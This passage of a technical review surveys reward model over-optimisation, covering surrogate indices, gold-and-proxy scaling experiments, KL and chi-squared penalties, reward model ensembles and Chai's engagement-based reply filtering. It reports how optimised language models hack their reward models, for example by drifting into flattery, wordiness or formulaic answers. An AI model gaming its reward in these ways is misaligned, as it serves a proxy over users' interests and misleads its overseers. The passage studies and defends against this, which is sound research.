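Suppose best-of-n sampling picks the highest-scoring of 100 responses. Each score is the response's true value plus noise, and the two are independent standard normal variables. The largest of 100 standard normal draws averages about 2.5. The scores have a variance of 2, so the highest score averages about 2.5 × √2 ≈ 3.5. True value and noise contribute equally to the variance, so on average half of that score is true value, or about 1.8. Selecting by true value instead would yield a response worth about 2.5 on average.

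Selection still helps in this example, since a random response is worth 0. With 10,000 draws, the winner scores about 5.4 and is worth about 2.7, so both the overestimate and the true value grow. This result depends on the normal distribution. With heavy-tailed errors, the highest scores can consist almost entirely of error.

Smith and Winkler correct for this by shrinking each estimate towards its prior expected value. If the noise has standard deviation σ, the expected true value given a score s is s/(1 + σ²). This correction leaves the ranking unchanged when σ is the same for every response, but it can change which response is chosen when some scores are noisier than others. For example, a familiar response with a score of 1.5 and σ = 0.5 has an expected true value of 1.2, whereas an unfamiliar one with a score of 3 and σ = 2 has an expected true value of only 0.6. A standard reward model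 outputs a score but no σ, so choosing the highest score would select the unfamiliar response.

### What searches on fitted surrogates have found

Offline model-based optimisation deals with both extrapolation and selection. It tries to find a good design, such as a protein, a material or a robot's body, using a fixed set of past experiments. *On the Learnability of Offline Model-Based Optimization* (2026) describes the usual procedure as fitting a surrogate to the data, then searching for inputs that the surrogate scores highly. Fine-tuning against a frozen reward model is the same procedure with responses as the designs.

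*Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization* (Trabucco, Kumar and colleagues, 2021) tested several such methods on seven tasks from Design-Bench, a benchmark for this problem. The simplest method fits a neural network to the data, then repeatedly changes a design in whatever direction raises the predicted score. On a task with 25,009 recorded designs for a robot's body, each described by 60 numbers, the best recorded design scored 0.565, but the method's best design scored 0.293. The scoring was lenient because it counted only the best of the 128 designs each method proposed, whereas a chatbot's users receive all of its replies.

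The same simple search did well on other tasks. For DNA sequences of eight letters, it reached 0.977, against 0.439 for the best sequence in the data. Only 65,536 such sequences exist, so the search could move little distance from the data. It also beat the recorded designs for superconductors, but there the benchmark scores new designs with another fitted model rather than a laboratory measurement, so the result is harder to interpret.

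Trabucco and colleagues' own method makes the surrogate pessimistic about the designs a search would find. During fitting, they start from recorded designs, take 50 steps uphill on the current surrogate, and add a term to the loss that lowers the predictions at the points reached:

$$\mathcal{L} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{data}}\big[(\hat{f}(x)-y)^2\big] + \alpha\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\text{search}}\big[\hat{f}(x)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{data}}\big[\hat{f}(x)\big]\Big)$$

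Here y is the measured value of a recorded design. The last term raises predictions on the recorded designs, which keeps the surrogate from becoming pessimistic everywhere. Averaged over the seven tasks, this method had a normalised score of 0.985, against 0.852 for the next best. As with the distance penalty in the toy case, the search still exploits errors if the coefficient α is too small, and never moves beyond the recorded designs if α is too large. In the toy case, a very pessimistic surrogate would have kept the company near x = 2, so it would have missed the gain available at x = 5.

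*ROOT* (2025) notes that fitted surrogates often predict erratically on unfamiliar inputs, and that scarce data limits all the remedies so far. *Conformal Candidate Certification for Offline Model-Based Optimization* (2026) builds a synthetic test in which the data cover inputs from −1.5 to 1.5 and all candidates lie between 1.55 and 3.0. The true function is about 1.7 near x = 1.85 and about 0.4 near x = 2.58, but the surrogate predicts values above the target across much of the region. Accepting every candidate with a high prediction lets in many bad ones, and rejecting everything outside the data would discard the good ones near 1.85. The proposed method accepts a candidate only if a statistical lower bound on its value clears the target.

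Good average accuracy does not make a surrogate reliable for optimisation. Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Learnability in Offline Data-driven Optimization*, review proofs that some families of functions are easy to learn from samples and easy to optimise when known, but that no algorithm can find a good optimum for them from a reasonable number of samples. A model can be accurate almost everywhere and still give no information about the small region that contains the best designs. Qian and colleagues also prove that, for several classical problems, accuracy along the path the search takes is sufficient. Their method, built on that idea, had the best average rank of 25 methods on five Design-Bench tasks, but that rank was 3.1, so it did not win on every task.

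Ma and Zhao (2026), in *When May a Model Replace the Experiment?*, studied how to tell in advance whether a surrogate will select good candidates. They fitted 432 surrogates on three tasks for which they knew the true value of every candidate, including 15,625 neural network designs. The usual measure of fit is R², the share of the variation in true values that a model explains. In the worst condition, its rank correlation with the quality of the surrogate's selections was only 0.33. A better check was to repeatedly draw a pool of candidates and measure the one the surrogate ranked best. The result had a rank correlation with performance in use of 0.89 to 0.99 with many measurements, and of 0.80 to 0.94 with 120 rounds.

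This happens because selection finds rare errors. If a surrogate badly overrates one candidate in a thousand, a random check of 100 will probably miss it, but a search that picks the top candidate from pools of 1,000 may select an overrated one more often than not. The experiments did not use text, but the argument doesn't depend on what the candidates are. For a reward model, it suggests collecting fresh judgements on the current policy's responses, especially the highest-scoring ones, because accuracy on a random sample of old responses is weak evidence of accuracy on these.

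### From replies to users

Even perfect predictions for single replies would have to be combined into a figure for users. Averaging over many replies cancels out independent errors, which may partly explain the correlation of 0.95 that Han and colleagues reported between their model's predictions and A/B test results. Averaging doesn't remove errors that all replies share, such as a tendency to overrate warm farewells.

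Averages over messages and averages over users can also move in opposite directions. Suppose 10 heavy users send 100 messages each and 90 light users send five each, so the heavy users send 69 per cent of the messages. A new model raises the chance of a heart by one percentage point for heavy users and lowers it by one point for light users. The average over messages rises by 0.38 points, while the average over users falls by 0.8 points. Longer or larger A/B tests don't necessarily remove this kind of distortion. Sigerson and colleagues warn that short experiments include too many highly active users and can miss people who didn't open the product during the test.

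The effect of a reply also depends on the replies before it. A user may like one compliment but be annoyed by the twentieth. A reward model that scores each reply in its logged context was trained on few conversations with 20 compliments, because earlier models rarely wrote them. Once fine-tuning has made compliments common, every later reply appears in a context outside the reward model's training data.

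### The surrogate index

The remaining step, from short-term behaviour to long-term outcomes, is the job of the surrogate index. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, set out the formal method. It combines an experiment, in which the long-term outcome is still unknown, with older data that contain both short-term and long-term outcomes. The index is the expected long-term outcome Y, given a person's short-term outcomes s and prior characteristics x:

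$$\mu(s,x) = \mathbb{E}\,[\,Y \mid S=s,\ X=x\,]$$

Analysts fit the index μ to the older data, compute it for everyone in the experiment, and subtract the control group's average from the test group's. If each extra active day in the first week goes with a 4-percentage-point higher chance of being active after six months, and a new chatbot adds 0.1 active days on average, the index predicts a gain of 0.4 percentage points.

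The estimate is correct under three assumptions:

- **Unconfoundedness.** Within the experiment, who gets the treatment is as good as random once one accounts for x. A proper A/B test ensures this.
- **Surrogacy.** Among people with the same s and x, the treatment carries no further information about Y. In practice this means that the treatment affects the long-term outcome only through the short-term outcomes in s, and that no hidden cause drives both.
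- **Comparability.** The relationship between short-term and long-term outcomes is the same in the older data as in the experiment.

Athey and colleagues prove that these assumptions cannot be tested with the two data sets, because neither contains both the treatment and the long-term outcome. They give an example close to engagement training. In data from informative advertisements, people who click are more likely to buy. A clickbait advertisement gets more clicks without making anyone more interested in the product, so an index based on clicks predicts purchases that never happen. Adding time spent on the seller's website to the index should reduce the error, since misled visitors tend to leave quickly.

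They also tested the method on a job-training programme in Riverside, California, with 5,445 participants and nine years of records. The programme raised average employment by 6.4 percentage points over the nine years. An index fitted to data from three other places gave an estimate of 1.1 points from the first three months of outcomes and 6.1 points from the first 18 months. Using the programme's effect in those 18 months as the long-term estimate would have given 11.7 points. A good index can therefore save years of waiting, but this one needed 18 months of data to come close to the measured effect.

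Hidden causes are a particular concern on online platforms. People with more free time use a product more both this week and next year, so old data exaggerate how much an extra session now will increase later use. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) shows that such confounding causes long-term effects to be overestimated. Sigerson and colleagues cite a 21-month advertising experiment at the music service Pandora, in which estimates from observational data were often biased and sometimes had the wrong sign.

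### The surrogate paradox

A treatment can raise a surrogate that itself raises the outcome, and still lower the outcome. *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (2016) calls this the surrogate paradox, following earlier work by Chen and colleagues. Clickbait with a harmful side effect would be one way to produce it. It can also arise when the whole effect passes through the surrogate, if people differ. Suppose a new chatbot ends its replies with questions, which makes everyone send more messages, and that half the users want quick answers while the other half enjoy the conversation:

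| Users | Extra messages per week | Effect of each extra message on the chance of returning | Total effect on the chance of returning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Want quick answers | +3 | −1 point | −3 points |
| Enjoy conversation | +1 | +2 points | +2 points |
| Average | +2 | +0.5 points | −0.5 points |

The new model raises the number of messages per user by 2 on average, and an extra message raises a user's chance of returning by half a percentage point on average. Multiplying the two gives a predicted gain in retention of 1 point, but retention falls by half a point because the model adds the most messages for users whom extra messages make less likely to return.

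*Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) lists three conditions that together rule out the surrogate paradox. The outcome must improve as the surrogate rises, the treatment must shift the surrogate's whole distribution upwards or leave it unchanged, and people with the same surrogate value must do at least as well with the treatment as without it. A company can check the second condition in a short A/B test. To check the third, it has to observe the long-term outcome under the new model, which the surrogate was meant to make unnecessary.

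Reversals seem to be rare in ordinary product tests. In *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) found 95 per cent agreement between short and long tests at Netflix. But their 14-day index identified only 65 to 79 per cent of the changes that Netflix would have launched based on the 63-day results. Both figures can be true only if such changes are a small minority of those tested, so much of the agreement came from tests where neither measurement supported a launch.

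Sigerson and colleagues also found that reversals concentrate in a few kinds of change, including changes to content quality. Facebook switched off some of its quality rules, including those against clickbait, for a random group of users. After a month these users were more active by most measures, but after two years they were less active. Fine-tuning a chatbot changes the quality of everything it writes, so reversals may be more common in fine-tuning than the low overall rate suggests.

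Their participants added that an index works only for the kind of experiment it was learned from, and may mislead when someone starts to optimise it. For example, past experiments might show that activity on day 7 predicts activity on day 60. A team could then raise day 7 activity by sending everyone a notification that day, but day 7 activity would no longer predict day 60 activity in the same way.

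Direct evidence on optimising against such an index is limited but partly encouraging. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) found that a customer-targeting rule optimised for revenue in the first one to six months did no detectably better than existing practice. By contrast, after the first month, the index's estimates of the effect on 18-month revenue were indistinguishable from the real ones. However, a rule that only assigns customers to treatments has far less room to exploit errors in its target than a language model that can write any reply.

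## Controlled experiments on over-optimising a reward model

To measure how far a policy can exploit its reward model, researchers need to know the true value of its replies throughout training. Paying people to judge that many replies is expensive. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) avoided this expense by using a large reward model in place of human judges, and most later experiments follow the same design.

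### A gold model and its proxies

Gao and colleagues call the large model the gold reward model and treat its score as the truth. Theirs had 6 billion parameters, or weights, and came from InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained to follow instructions. The experiment ran as follows:

1. A language model wrote pairs of responses to the same prompts.
2. The gold model scored both responses in each pair, and the researchers recorded the higher-scoring one as preferred. They made 100,000 such comparisons and set a tenth of them aside for testing.
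3. They fitted smaller reward models, the proxies, to the comparisons. The proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters.
4. They optimised a policy, usually one with 1.2 billion parameters, against one proxy by best-of-n sampling or PPO. They recorded the gold score along the way but did not use it in the optimisation.

A proxy stands in for the gold model roughly as a company's reward model stands in for its users, except that the researchers can look up the true value of any response. They shifted all scores so that the starting policy averaged zero, and scaled the gold scores to a standard deviation of 1. As optimisation continued, the proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell.

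Scores on single prompts are much less regular than the averages. One test prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With ten draws, a 12-million-parameter proxy picked "A sponge", which had a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. With 100 draws, it picked a sentence about tornadoes, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. With 30,000 draws, it picked a remark about potholes, and the gold score rose to 0.55.

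### The fitted curves

Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against d, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the starting policy. For best-of-n, the divergence follows from n alone. If U is the quantile of the best of n draws, selection multiplies the probability of a response at quantile u by n·u^(n−1). Averaging the logarithm of that factor, and using the fact that log U averages −1/n, gives

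$$\mathrm{KL} = \log n + (n-1)\,\mathbb{E}[\log U] = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

The logarithms are natural, so the unit is the nat. The curves that fitted the gold score were

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta\log d)$$

where α governs the rise and β the decline, with separate values for each method.

For best-of-n with α = 1 and β = 0.25, the slope of the curve is 1 − 0.5d, so the gold score peaks at d = 2, a KL of 4 nats. Solving log n − (n − 1)/n = 4 gives n ≈ 147. The gain returns to zero at d = 4. For reinforcement learning with α = 1 and β = 0.5, the slope is 0.5 − 0.5 log d, so the score peaks at d = e ≈ 2.72 and the gain returns to zero at d = e² ≈ 7.39.

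| d | KL (nats) | Draws needed for best-of-n | Gold gain, best-of-n | Gold gain, reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 6 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 4 | 147 | 1.00 | 1.31 |
| 2.72 | 7.4 | 4,400 | 0.87 | 1.36 |
| 3 | 9 | 22,000 | 0.75 | 1.35 |
| 4 | 16 | 24 million | 0.00 | 1.23 |

The coefficients are invented, so the table does not show which method is better, but it does show why best-of-n is hard to over-optimise in a product. Sixteen draws per message already give a gain of 0.90, and most companies would find it too expensive to go past 147. Reinforcement learning has no such limit. Gao and colleagues found that, without a penalty, the KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so d grows steadily and a long enough run passes the peak.

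The peak for reinforcement learning is also hard to predict, because it lies at d = exp(α/β − 1). If β in the example were 0.45 instead of 0.5, the peak would be at a KL divergence of 11.5 nats instead of 7.4.

Gao and colleagues found both formulas by trying several and keeping those that fitted best. They chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it can't be right for very small changes to the policy.

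They attribute the decline mainly to extrapolation, as when a proxy has learned that longer answers are better and keeps rewarding length beyond the range where that was true. The optimiser's curse alone would not cause a decline if the noise were independent and normally distributed.

### What moves the peak

Larger proxies allowed more optimisation and a higher peak. In the reinforcement learning runs, α was nearly the same for every proxy size, and β fell smoothly as the proxy grew.

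More comparisons also helped, but below about 2,000, proxies of every size did little better than guessing. At 2,000, the average test loss was 0.686, compared with 0.693 for guessing. Training on the same 2,000 comparisons four times lowered the loss only to 0.684, while one pass over 8,000 different comparisons lowered it to 0.655.

Gao and colleagues tested only two policy sizes, 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, and over-optimisation differed little between them. The larger policy started with a higher gold score and gained less, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was almost the same.

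In Gao and colleagues' PPO runs, adding a KL penalty raised the proxy score at a given distance from the starting policy but did not change the gold score. For the gold score, the penalty had the same effect as stopping the run early, because it made the policy settle at a shorter distance. Lambert writes that a higher penalty reduces over-optimisation at a given distance. These runs did not show that, but Gao and colleagues warn that their result may depend on the training settings.

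Their formula also gives an estimate of what a company gains by refitting the reward model during training. If the policy covers a total distance d in k equal legs, with a fresh reward model for each, the gold score becomes

$$R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta\log d + \beta\log k)$$

In the example above, a policy optimised against one frozen proxy has no gain left at d = 7.39. If a new proxy replaces the first one halfway, the gain at the end is 2.56. This assumes that α and β are the same before and after the replacement and that the distances add up, neither of which Gao and colleagues tested.

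### Later tests of the curves

Later work supports the rise and fall more firmly than the exact formulas. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) reproduced this pattern with a different family of models, using a proxy with 1.3 billion parameters and a gold model with 6.7 billion.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found over-optimisation in DPO and similar methods, which have no separate reward model to exploit. It used win rates judged by GPT-4 in place of the gold score. The formula for reinforcement learning fitted these win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. A quadratic in d, the general form of the best-of-n curve, fitted about as well as that formula. The data therefore support a rise and then a fall in win rate, but they don't settle which equation describes it.

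Gao and colleagues could not find a clean law for the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. Suppose that the true values of responses are independent normal variables with standard deviation σ. A set of M comparisons involves at most 2M responses and holds no information about any others, so a policy can't expect to do better than the best of those 2M. The best of m normal draws exceeds the average by at most σ√(2 log m). A similar argument limits the gain of a policy that has moved K nats to σ√(2K), which is proportional to d and matches the rising part of Gao and colleagues' curves. Together these give

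$$\text{gain} \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

where p is the share of all possible responses that suit a given prompt. If p is 1, going from 3,000 to 300,000 comparisons raises the ceiling set by the data by only about a quarter. The KL divergence worth spending likewise grows only with the logarithm of the data.

Aouad and colleagues tested this with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, √(log M) explained 99.2 per cent of the variation in the peak gold score, against 57 per cent for M itself. But log M explained 99.0 per cent, and the square root did significantly better only for the larger proxies. All the test prompts were new, so the proxies could succeed only by generalising beyond the responses they were trained on, which the theory assumes is impossible. The good fit is therefore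 a useful regularity but does not prove the mechanism. The tests covered only best-of-n and a reweighting of sampled responses, with no policy training.

### When a KL penalty is enough

A KL penalty applies equally whether the reward model is right or wrong, so it works only if serious errors lie far from the starting policy. According to *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), a KL limit guarantees that reward hacking stays rare if the limit is small and the starting policy rarely hacks. If the starting policy exploits an error in one reply in a thousand, a limit of 0.1 nats keeps the new policy's rate below 4 per cent, but a limit of 2.8 nats allows a rate of 50 per cent. In the best-of-n example, the gold score peaks at 4 nats, so a limit loose enough to allow the full gain would also allow frequent hacking.

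Over-optimisation also depends on how large the reward model's errors can get. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) treats the reward as the true value plus an error. It calls a distribution heavy-tailed if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential. It proves that if the reward is heavy-tailed under the starting policy, some policies achieve an arbitrarily high average reward at an arbitrarily small KL divergence from that policy.

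For example, suppose the chance that an error exceeds t is 1/t², so errors above 10,000 occur in one response out of 100 million. If a new policy produces them in one response out of a thousand and otherwise behaves as before, its average reward rises by more than 10, while the KL divergence is only about 0.001 × log(100,000) ≈ 0.01 nats. Users would see almost no change, and none of the extra reward reflects an improvement. If the chance of an error above t were e^(−t) instead, a policy that produced these errors equally often would have a KL divergence of about 10 nats.

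When errors have light tails, the outcome depends on how they relate to true value. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the two are independent and true value has no upper limit, weakening the penalty raises true value without bound. In their counterexample without independence, mediocre responses have large random errors and all others have none. Strong selection then mostly picks mediocre responses whose errors happen to raise their scores, and optimising harder does not shift the policy towards better responses.

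Kwa and colleagues checked two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, by scoring tens of thousands of random or generated texts. The rewards looked mostly light-tailed. A search for adversarial texts also found no exploit that needed only a small KL divergence. Using the best text it found in 1 per cent of replies would require 13 nats and add about 0.02 to the average reward. Since Gao and colleagues nevertheless saw the gold score fall, Kwa and colleagues think that errors and true value were not independent in that experiment. They also stress that their theorem shows that bad policies exist, not that training will find them.

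A bounded reward can't have heavy tails. The predicted probability of a heart never exceeds 1, so using it as the reward avoids the failure caused by heavy tails. A Bradley-Terry score has no such limit. A policy trained against the classifier can still be over-optimised, because the classifier can rank bad replies above good ones.

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines a proxy as a reward that has a positive correlation r with the true reward on the starting policy's behaviour. It defines reward hacking as occurring when the optimised policy has a lower true reward than the starting policy. In a traffic simulation, average speed correlated with short journeys under normal driving. A policy optimised for average speed made its cars block the motorway slip roads, so traffic on the motorway flowed freely while the cars queued behind them waited indefinitely.

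Measure the gains in true reward and proxy reward, ΔR and ΔR̃, in standard deviations under the starting policy π₀. For single responses, Laidlaw and colleagues prove that

$$\Delta R \ge \frac{1}{r}\left(\Delta\tilde{R} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right), \qquad \chi^2 = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)} - 1\right]$$

With r = 0.8, a policy that raises the proxy by one standard deviation at χ² = 1 must raise the true reward by at least (1 − 0.6)/0.8 = 0.5 standard deviations. If the same proxy gain takes χ² = 4, the lower bound is −0.25 standard deviations, so the true reward may not improve.

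This suggests penalising the χ² divergence instead of the KL divergence. A response that becomes 10,000 times as likely contributes 9.2 to the average that defines KL and 9,999 to the one that defines χ², so the χ² penalty penalises text the starting policy would rarely write far more heavily. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) also supports a stricter penalty. With artificially heavy-tailed proxies, the gold score rose and then fell under a KL penalty. Penalties based on higher-order Rényi divergences, which also give large probability ratios more weight, kept the proxy and gold scores closer together.

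In Laidlaw and colleagues' language-model experiment, the starting policy had a true reward of 16.37, as measured by a larger reward model. Training without a penalty reduced it to 9.16. Training with a KL penalty instead raised it from 16.37 to 16.81, and a χ² penalty raised it to 16.94. Nearly all the benefit came from using either penalty, since the difference between the two is smaller than the standard deviation of the KL runs (0.27). Laidlaw and colleagues report each method at the strength that gave the best true reward, and a company that can't observe the true reward can't choose the strength this way.

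In another of their experiments, a simulation of insulin treatment, policies that gave slightly less insulin at each step stayed close to the starting policy on each dose but left patients with blood sugar far outside the healthy range. Penalising changes in the states patients reached, as well as in individual doses, worked much better. A chatbot could drift in the same way if each reply is only slightly more flattering than the last and the user's next message builds on it. The usual KL penalty compares replies given the conversation so far, so it doesn't measure how the conversations themselves change.

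### Ensembles of reward models

Another defence is to fit several reward models and distrust responses on which they disagree. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) fitted five proxies to the same comparisons with different random seeds, which changed the starting values of the output layer and the order of the examples. Their gold model had 7 billion parameters. In some experiments they also flipped 25 per cent of the labels, because human annotators often disagree at about that rate.

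They combined the five scores by taking the mean, taking the lowest, or subtracting a multiple λ of the variance from the mean:

$$R(x,y) = \bar{r}(x,y) - \lambda\,\mathrm{Var}\big(r_1(x,y),\dots,r_5(x,y)\big)$$

Suppose five reward models give one response scores of 1.9, 2.0, 2.0, 2.0 and 2.1, and another 1.0, 1.0, 1.5, 2.0 and 5.0. The second response has the higher mean, 2.1 to 2.0, because one model gave it 5.0. The first has the higher minimum, 1.9 to 1.0. It also scores higher, 2.0 to 1.0, when the variance is multiplied by λ = 0.5 and subtracted from the mean.

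*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) gives a theoretical reason for such a penalty. In its analysis, an adversary can lower the reward, but a second penalty, scaled by a coefficient c, discourages the adversary from departing from what the evidence supports. If the uncertainty about a reward is normal with mean μ and variance s², the worst-case reward is μ − s²/(2c), which has the same form as the formula above.

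With best-of-n sampling of up to 12,500 draws, Coste and colleagues saw no over-optimisation when they used the lowest score or the variance penalty. Optimising the plain mean still led to over-optimisation when the labels were noisy. With PPO, both the lowest score and the variance penalty reduced over-optimisation, but they eliminated it only when the researchers added a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01. A single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2, which noticeably limited the gold score.

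Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, were less optimistic. Their data were human judgements of dialogue and summaries, and labels for whether one text supports another. For each task and model size, they fitted 25 reward models, using five separately pretrained language models with five fine-tuning seeds each. The reward models performed almost equally well on ordinary test data. The smallest dialogue models, for example, averaged 66.7 per cent pairwise accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.7 points. But given the same 16 responses, two models with different pretraining scored different ones highest more than half the time, in both dialogue and summarisation.

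Reward models that shared their pretraining agreed more, partly because they overrated the same responses. Ensembles whose members had different pretraining therefore generalised better than ensembles whose members differed only in fine-tuning, the kind Coste and colleagues used. Both kinds did better than a single model. The level of Bradley-Terry scores is arbitrary, so taking the lowest or median score across several models would be meaningless. To prevent this, Eisenstein and colleagues added a loss term that keeps the scores in each pair centred near zero.

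Even the more varied ensembles did not stop every kind of hacking. Summarisers became too brief when trained for factual accuracy and too wordy when trained for quality, and assistants fell into formulaic answers. The members of an ensemble disagree only where the data leave room for different interpretations, so they all learn any misleading pattern that runs through the data. The members of an ensemble trained on hearts would probably all give farewells similarly high scores. The gold-and-proxy design can't reveal this kind of error because it treats the gold model's preferences as correct, which may be one reason why Coste and colleagues' results look better.

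Correcting an error that reward models share requires evidence from outside those models. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) uses a small sample of true rewards to tune how much weight a system gives to its models when it generates responses. For a product, those true rewards would have to come from users. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) concludes that optimising less doesn't repair an unreliable reward, and that a better-shaped reward still fails under enough optimisation, so developers need to work on both the reward and the amount of optimisation.

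### The gold score is not user behaviour

In all of the gold-and-proxy experiments, the score that rises and falls comes from another neural network. Gao and colleagues name this as the main limitation of their study. Their design measures the gap between a proxy and the labels it learned from, but not the gap between those labels and what people want. Laidlaw and colleagues ran into the second gap when they found that a policy could hack their larger reward model too, so they did not use that model as a training target for comparison.

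Gold and proxy models may also make similar mistakes, since both start from language models trained on similar text. The measured decline would then understate the real one. In an experiment Lambert describes, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) instead split a set of human comparisons in half, fitted a reward model to each half, and trained the policy against one of them. After about 150,000 training samples, further gains on that model stopped carrying over to the other. Eisenstein and colleagues note that the two reward models shared their pretraining, so this check may also have missed errors common to both.

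Unlike users, a gold model also scores any single response instantly and gives it the same score each time. There is good reason to expect that performance with real users would also rise and then fall during optimisation, but no reason to expect the same α and β or a peak at the same KL divergence.

To find its own peak, a company has to A/B test several checkpoints from a training run with users. The early checkpoints show how fast the metric rises but provide little information about β. Estimating β requires at least one checkpoint from late enough in the run that the curve has bent, so some users will have to try a model that may already be over-optimised.

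## Filtering outputs by predicted engagement: Chai and Nextdoor

In 2023, two companies reported using reward models fitted to their own users' behaviour in live products: Chai Research, which runs an entertainment chatbot app, and Nextdoor, a social network for neighbourhoods. Both used the reward model mainly to filter outputs through best-of-n sampling. Their language models are long out of date, but both companies tested their products with and without the filter, so the results show what a surrogate adds when it is used only to select outputs.

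### Labels taken from ordinary chats

Chai's users talk to chatbots that play friends, mentors or fictional characters. Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, took labels automatically from three things users already did. They decided against paying annotators to rank replies because that is slow and expensive, and because annotators find it hard to judge how engaging a reply is.

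The first signal was whether the user continued the conversation. A reply got a 1 if the user sent at least K more messages after it, and a 0 otherwise. In a conversation with 11 replies and K = 2, the first nine replies would get a 1 and the last two a 0. The second signal was whether the user pressed a button to regenerate the reply, which gave the rejected reply a 0. The third was a rating of one to four stars, which the app requested for 5 per cent of replies.

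In a blog post on the system, Chai reports serving over 70 million replies a day, of which users regenerated about 20 per cent and rated about 1 per cent. Retries on Chai are therefore about 200 times as common as hearts on Meta AI.

The continuation label is also noisy, because people stop chatting for many reasons unrelated to the last reply. For example, the app limited non-paying users to 70 messages a day. Irvine and colleagues found a spike in conversations of exactly that length, and the last reply in each counts as unengaging.

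The reward model was a classifier built on GPT-2, a small language model. The smallest version had 124 million parameters. The chatbot was GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model that Chai had fine-tuned on novels and other literature because ordinary dialogue data made it bland. For each message, the reward model selected one of four replies.

Long conversations produce more training examples than short ones, so the reward model will partly learn to recognise talkative users. This does little harm in a filter, because all four candidates are replies to the same user in the same conversation.

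### Twelve-hour tests in place of thirty-day ones

Chai's main product metric was day-30 retention, the share of new users who send at least one message on the thirtieth day after joining. Measuring it takes a month, during which Chai must keep each user on the same model, and a bad model can drive people away. Measuring retention also takes many users. Chai does not publish its retention rate, but if it were 10 per cent, a test with 10,000 users in each group could reliably detect only relative lifts of about 12 per cent or more.

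For everyday decisions, the company therefore used mean conversation length, which it could measure in 12 hours. It randomly assigned new and existing users to the chatbot with or without a reward model, and extended the test if a group had fewer than 20,000 sessions. If a reward model beat the previous best on conversation length, the company then ran a 30-day retention test on it, with at least 10,000 new users in each group.

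On one day in October 2022, half of all conversations had ten messages or fewer, while 0.1 per cent had more than 5,000. A few very long conversations would dominate the mean length, so Irvine and colleagues counted only conversations of at most 100 messages. This makes the metric steadier, but the mean can fall when a conversation gets longer. For example, three conversations of 10, 10 and 90 messages have a mean of 36.7. If a better model extends the longest one to 120 messages, that conversation is excluded and the mean falls to 10.

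The filter lengthened conversations in nearly every test. Increasing the training data helped most, with ten times as many examples adding about 11 percentage points to the gain. A reward model ten times as large added about 5. Star ratings were less useful as labels, perhaps because 84 per cent of them were four stars. A model that predicted whether a rating would be at least three stars lengthened conversations by 9.8 per cent. One that predicted whether it would be exactly four stars lengthened them by 1.2 per cent, which is within the margin of error. Avoiding poor replies seems to have mattered more than finding outstanding ones.

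Drawing more candidates lengthened conversations further, by 6.9 per cent with eight draws and 13.6 per cent with sixteen, compared with four. But more draws require more computation, and users dislike waiting. When Chai added an artificial delay of two seconds, conversations became 6.1 per cent shorter, a loss almost as large as the gain from going from four draws to eight. The company kept n at four and explained in its blog post that 32 draws would have been too slow even to test.

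The paper's abstract claims a gain of up to 70 per cent in conversation length, but the largest gain among the experiments the paper describes is 54 per cent. Part of that came from switching to Pygmalion, another fine-tuned version of GPT-J, which lengthened conversations by 16 per cent without any filter. The results also varied more between tests than the stated margins of error suggest. The same small reward model, applied to the same chatbot, lengthened conversations by 28 per cent in one test and 37 per cent in another. The published text still has placeholders where some figures should be, so its exact numbers deserve some caution.

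### The longest chats did not go with the best retention

The most informative test ran for 30 days and assigned separate groups of new users to one of three reward models or to none. The reward models differed only in the label they predicted. All changes are percentages relative to the group without a reward model.

| Event the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Share of replies regenerated | Day-30 retention |
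|---|---|---|---|
| The user continues | +23.6 | −8.7 | +12.1 (± 4.4) |
| The user does not retry | +3.6 | −7.9 | +24.7 (± 4.5) |
| Both | +16.8 | −8.2 | +30.3 (± 4.5) |

All three filters raised both conversation length and retention, so conversation length correctly showed that filtering helped. But it was a poor guide to which filter to use, because the reward model that lengthened conversations most had the smallest gain in retention, and the one that barely lengthened them had about twice that gain. Under Chai's usual rule, a reward model that lengthened conversations by 3.6 per cent would probably never have reached a retention test.

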